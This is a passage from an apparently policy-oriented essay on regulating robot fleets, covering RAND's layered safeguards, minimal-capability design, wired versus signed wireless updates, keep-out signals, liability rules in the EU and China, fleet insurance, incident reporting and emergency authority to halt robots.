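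A rule based on control would address the danger better than a ban by country of origin. It could require makers of any nationality to let the operator approve updates, keep the keys for American robots in the United States, and limit how many robots each key can control. Compliance would be harder to check than a factory's address, and a hostile maker could still build in some hidden functions. A ban by origin is easier to justify for robots on military bases, where even a small chance of sabotage may be unacceptable, than for robotic lawnmowers.

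### RAND's three layers

Vermeer and colleagues, whose port scenario assumed a flaw common to many robots, propose a framework that does not depend mainly on origin. They arrange the safeguards as a pyramid:

1. **Safe design** is the base. Robots should work safely around people, tolerate damage and faults, and reach a safe place when they can no longer function. People should monitor the critical points of hazardous work.
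2. **Security rules** form the middle layer. They would protect robots from physical tampering as well as hacking.
3. **Legal tools** are at the top. They include liability, standards, laws on how people use robots, and bans on the most dangerous uses or combinations of features.

The central proposal for hardware is minimal capability, meaning that a robot should have only the features its job requires. Makers would have to justify adding arms, speed or computing power. The rules would also vary with the setting. A robot vacuum could work in most homes and offices with little regulation but would be banned from a military command centre, where it might spy on people.

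Vermeer and colleagues present their specific proposals as examples that need further study. Authorities would find some much easier to enforce than others.

| Proposal | Could authorities enforce it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal capability | Partly, by checking designs before sale | Robots that can do fewer jobs |
| Keep-out signals around people and vulnerable sites | Only if the safety controller obeys the signal | A transmitter at each site and a receiver on each robot |
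| Software updates only by wire | Yes, for new models | New charging stations and slower repairs |
| Beacons that announce a robot's location and status | Yes, but a compromised robot could lie | Less privacy for owners |
| Bans on some combinations of abilities | Only with measurable definitions | Loss of the most versatile robots |

Minimal capability is the most promising of these for a fleet, because it still works after every other defence has failed. An intruder who takes over 1,000 delivery carts without arms still cannot make them grasp anything. But the principle conflicts with the main reason for building humanoids, which is that one machine can do many jobs. A buyer might need three specialized robots to replace one humanoid. The restriction adds almost no cost for a hospital that only wants medicines delivered, but it might make automation too expensive for a small workshop.

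The bans are harder to define. Vermeer and colleagues suggest keeping AGI out of the software that controls robots, and perhaps banning mobile, dexterous robots from some sensitive places if they have enough computing power to run it. Experts do not agree on a test for AGI, so an inspector could not tell whether a given model breaks the rule. An inspector could measure the speed of a robot's processor, but as models become more efficient, a processor within the limit could run more capable models. Vermeer and colleagues admit that a company might follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and that criminals would ignore it. They find few, if any, ways to restrict combinations of abilities without economic harm.

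Experts have similar doubts about AI law in general. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists to evaluate 11 categories of measures. The specialists expressed limited optimism that the measures were feasible. The study dates from early 2025 and did not focus on robots.

Another objection is that robots inside private buildings may need no new laws. *Make Room for Robots* (Moe and Andrews, 2026) compares them with automated heating, lighting and security systems, which now serve more than 40% of commercial floor space in the United States. Building codes, workplace safety rules, insurance and inspections already covered these systems when they arrived. This is a good argument against requiring a special permit for every cleaning robot. It is less convincing for a fleet, because a fire inspector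 examines one building and would not notice that the same account also controls the robots in 500 others.

### Where the proposals conflict

Requiring robots to be updated by wire would block wireless tampering with updates but delay urgent repairs. If each robot updated while charging once a day, and charging times were spread evenly over the day, half the fleet would still have a flaw 12 hours after the maker released a fix. That is slow compared with an attack that spreads by Bluetooth in seconds, but no slower than a careful staged release. The requirement would disrupt robotaxis and warehouse robots little because they already return to a depot.

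Requiring wired updates would work less well for household robots. Most charging docks carry only power, so millions of owners would need new docks or would have to connect a cable themselves, and many would never do either. For these robots, a signed wireless update installed while the robot is on its dock is probably safer than a wired update that is never installed. Operators could also keep a wireless command that only switches off a vulnerable function, and deliver the permanent repair by wire.

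Limits on computing power are meant to keep a robot from running an advanced model by itself, but its maker may run the model in the cloud instead. The robot then depends on its connection and on servers shared with thousands of others. China's new standard instead requires cars to cope alone when communication fails. A better compromise would be to give each robot enough computing power to stop, balance and avoid people without help, and to restrict what it can do beyond that.

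Vermeer and colleagues would ban wireless reception except from authorized sources, but they also want robots to receive keep-out signals, shutdown commands and instructions from human controllers. Each of these is another way to influence many robots. Someone with a fake keep-out transmitter could herd delivery robots into one corridor or hold them away from a ward that needs medicine. Signed signals would prevent simple fakes, but someone with a stolen signing key could still forge them. A keep-out signal should therefore be able to stop or divert robots only within a short distance, and should never be able to change their software.

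A beacon helps people and other robots recognize a machine that has broken down, but a hijacked robot can keep broadcasting a normal status. Public beacons could also help thieves find expensive robots or let strangers identify homes that have a robot. A beacon that only the building's own system can read would avoid most of these risks, but passers-by couldn't use it.

### Who pays when many robots fail

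Someone injured by a single robot can usually identify it and sue its owner or maker. Harm from a fleet is harder to trace. If a robotaxi stopped during a blackout and an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, the patient's family would have to prove that the injury was caused by the car rather than by the illness, the traffic or the power company. The robotaxi firm might reply that its car behaved as designed.

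New EU rules on product liability make some of these cases easier. They treat software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A maker may have to pay for harm from a faulty update or a security flaw it failed to fix, and it can't reduce what it owes the victim just because a hacker exploited the flaw. The rules cover injury and damage to private property but not a business's lost income, so a shop whose street was blocked for a day could not use them to claim for lost sales.

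In China, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 that lets people seek compensation from the manufacturer when a defective automated car causes a crash. Courts can order companies to hand over complete driving records. The guidance concerns crashes and leaves open what happens when cars block traffic without crashing.

Insuring a fleet is also difficult because one fault can cause claims from many robots at once. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a claim for $1 million. The average is $1 million a year. If the claims are independent, a reserve of $5 million is enough in more than 99.9% of years. If one shared fault causes them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year the fault occurs. Compulsory insurance for each robot, such as China's draft traffic law would require for automated cars, helps with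 ordinary accidents but may not cover a loss on this scale. Insurers could charge less for a fleet with separate keys and staged updates, which would give operators a reason to adopt these measures before any law requires them.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Authorities may not learn about harmful events that fall outside their reporting rules. American rules require companies to report many crashes involving automated cars, but a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching it does not count as a crash. The EU's new reporting duty covers exploited flaws and serious security incidents, so it would not apply to an overload of remote staff, and the law largely excludes cars. UN Regulation 155 requires only annual reports on attacks. Xinhua's *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布* (2026) reports that China's ministry is still planning supporting standards for exchanging data on safety events.

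The gap matters because fleet failures are rare and each company sees only its own. Waymo would not tell a city hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic, and the findings on Wuhan remained unpublished months later. A useful rule would require a report whenever, say, ten robots or 1% of a fleet stop or misbehave within an hour, possibly from a common cause. The report should include the number of robots, the time each took to recover and the part they shared. Publishing these reports would help other operators, though technical details that an intruder could use can wait until the repair is complete.

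Vermeer and colleagues point to American aviation, where one agency regulates flying and a separate one investigates accidents. An independent investigator for robot fleets could examine a stoppage without having to defend its own earlier approval of the machines. Different authorities currently oversee robots used in homes, hospitals and streets, even when the robots share a maker and a server.

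### Authority to halt a fleet

Most of the powers in these laws are too slow for an emergency. European authorities can order a recall, and the FCC can refuse a new model, but neither step stops a robot that is already moving. But under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can mark an area, and a robotaxi company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This would help at a fire or a flood. Because it relies on the company's own control system, it might achieve nothing if an intruder had taken over that system or if the cars were already stuck.

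National borders can also make it harder for officials to stop a harmful update. Suppose a Spanish hospital uses robots whose maker runs its servers in another country. Spanish officials can order the hospital to switch the robots off and can stop further sales in Spain, but they can't compel staff in a foreign data centre to withdraw the update immediately. They could have the connection blocked, but the robots would keep any program they had already received and couldn't receive the maker's repair. Hospitals in other countries that use the same robots might not hear of the problem for days.

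A single international stop key would work quickly, but anyone who stole it could halt robots in every country. It would be safer to let each country order a stop for robots on its own territory, using keys that work only there, and to notify the other countries through a shared alert. The operator would carry out the order, so officials would not need direct control of the robots. Local staff would still need a physical way to stop each robot if the operator failed to act. None of the rules described here creates such a system.
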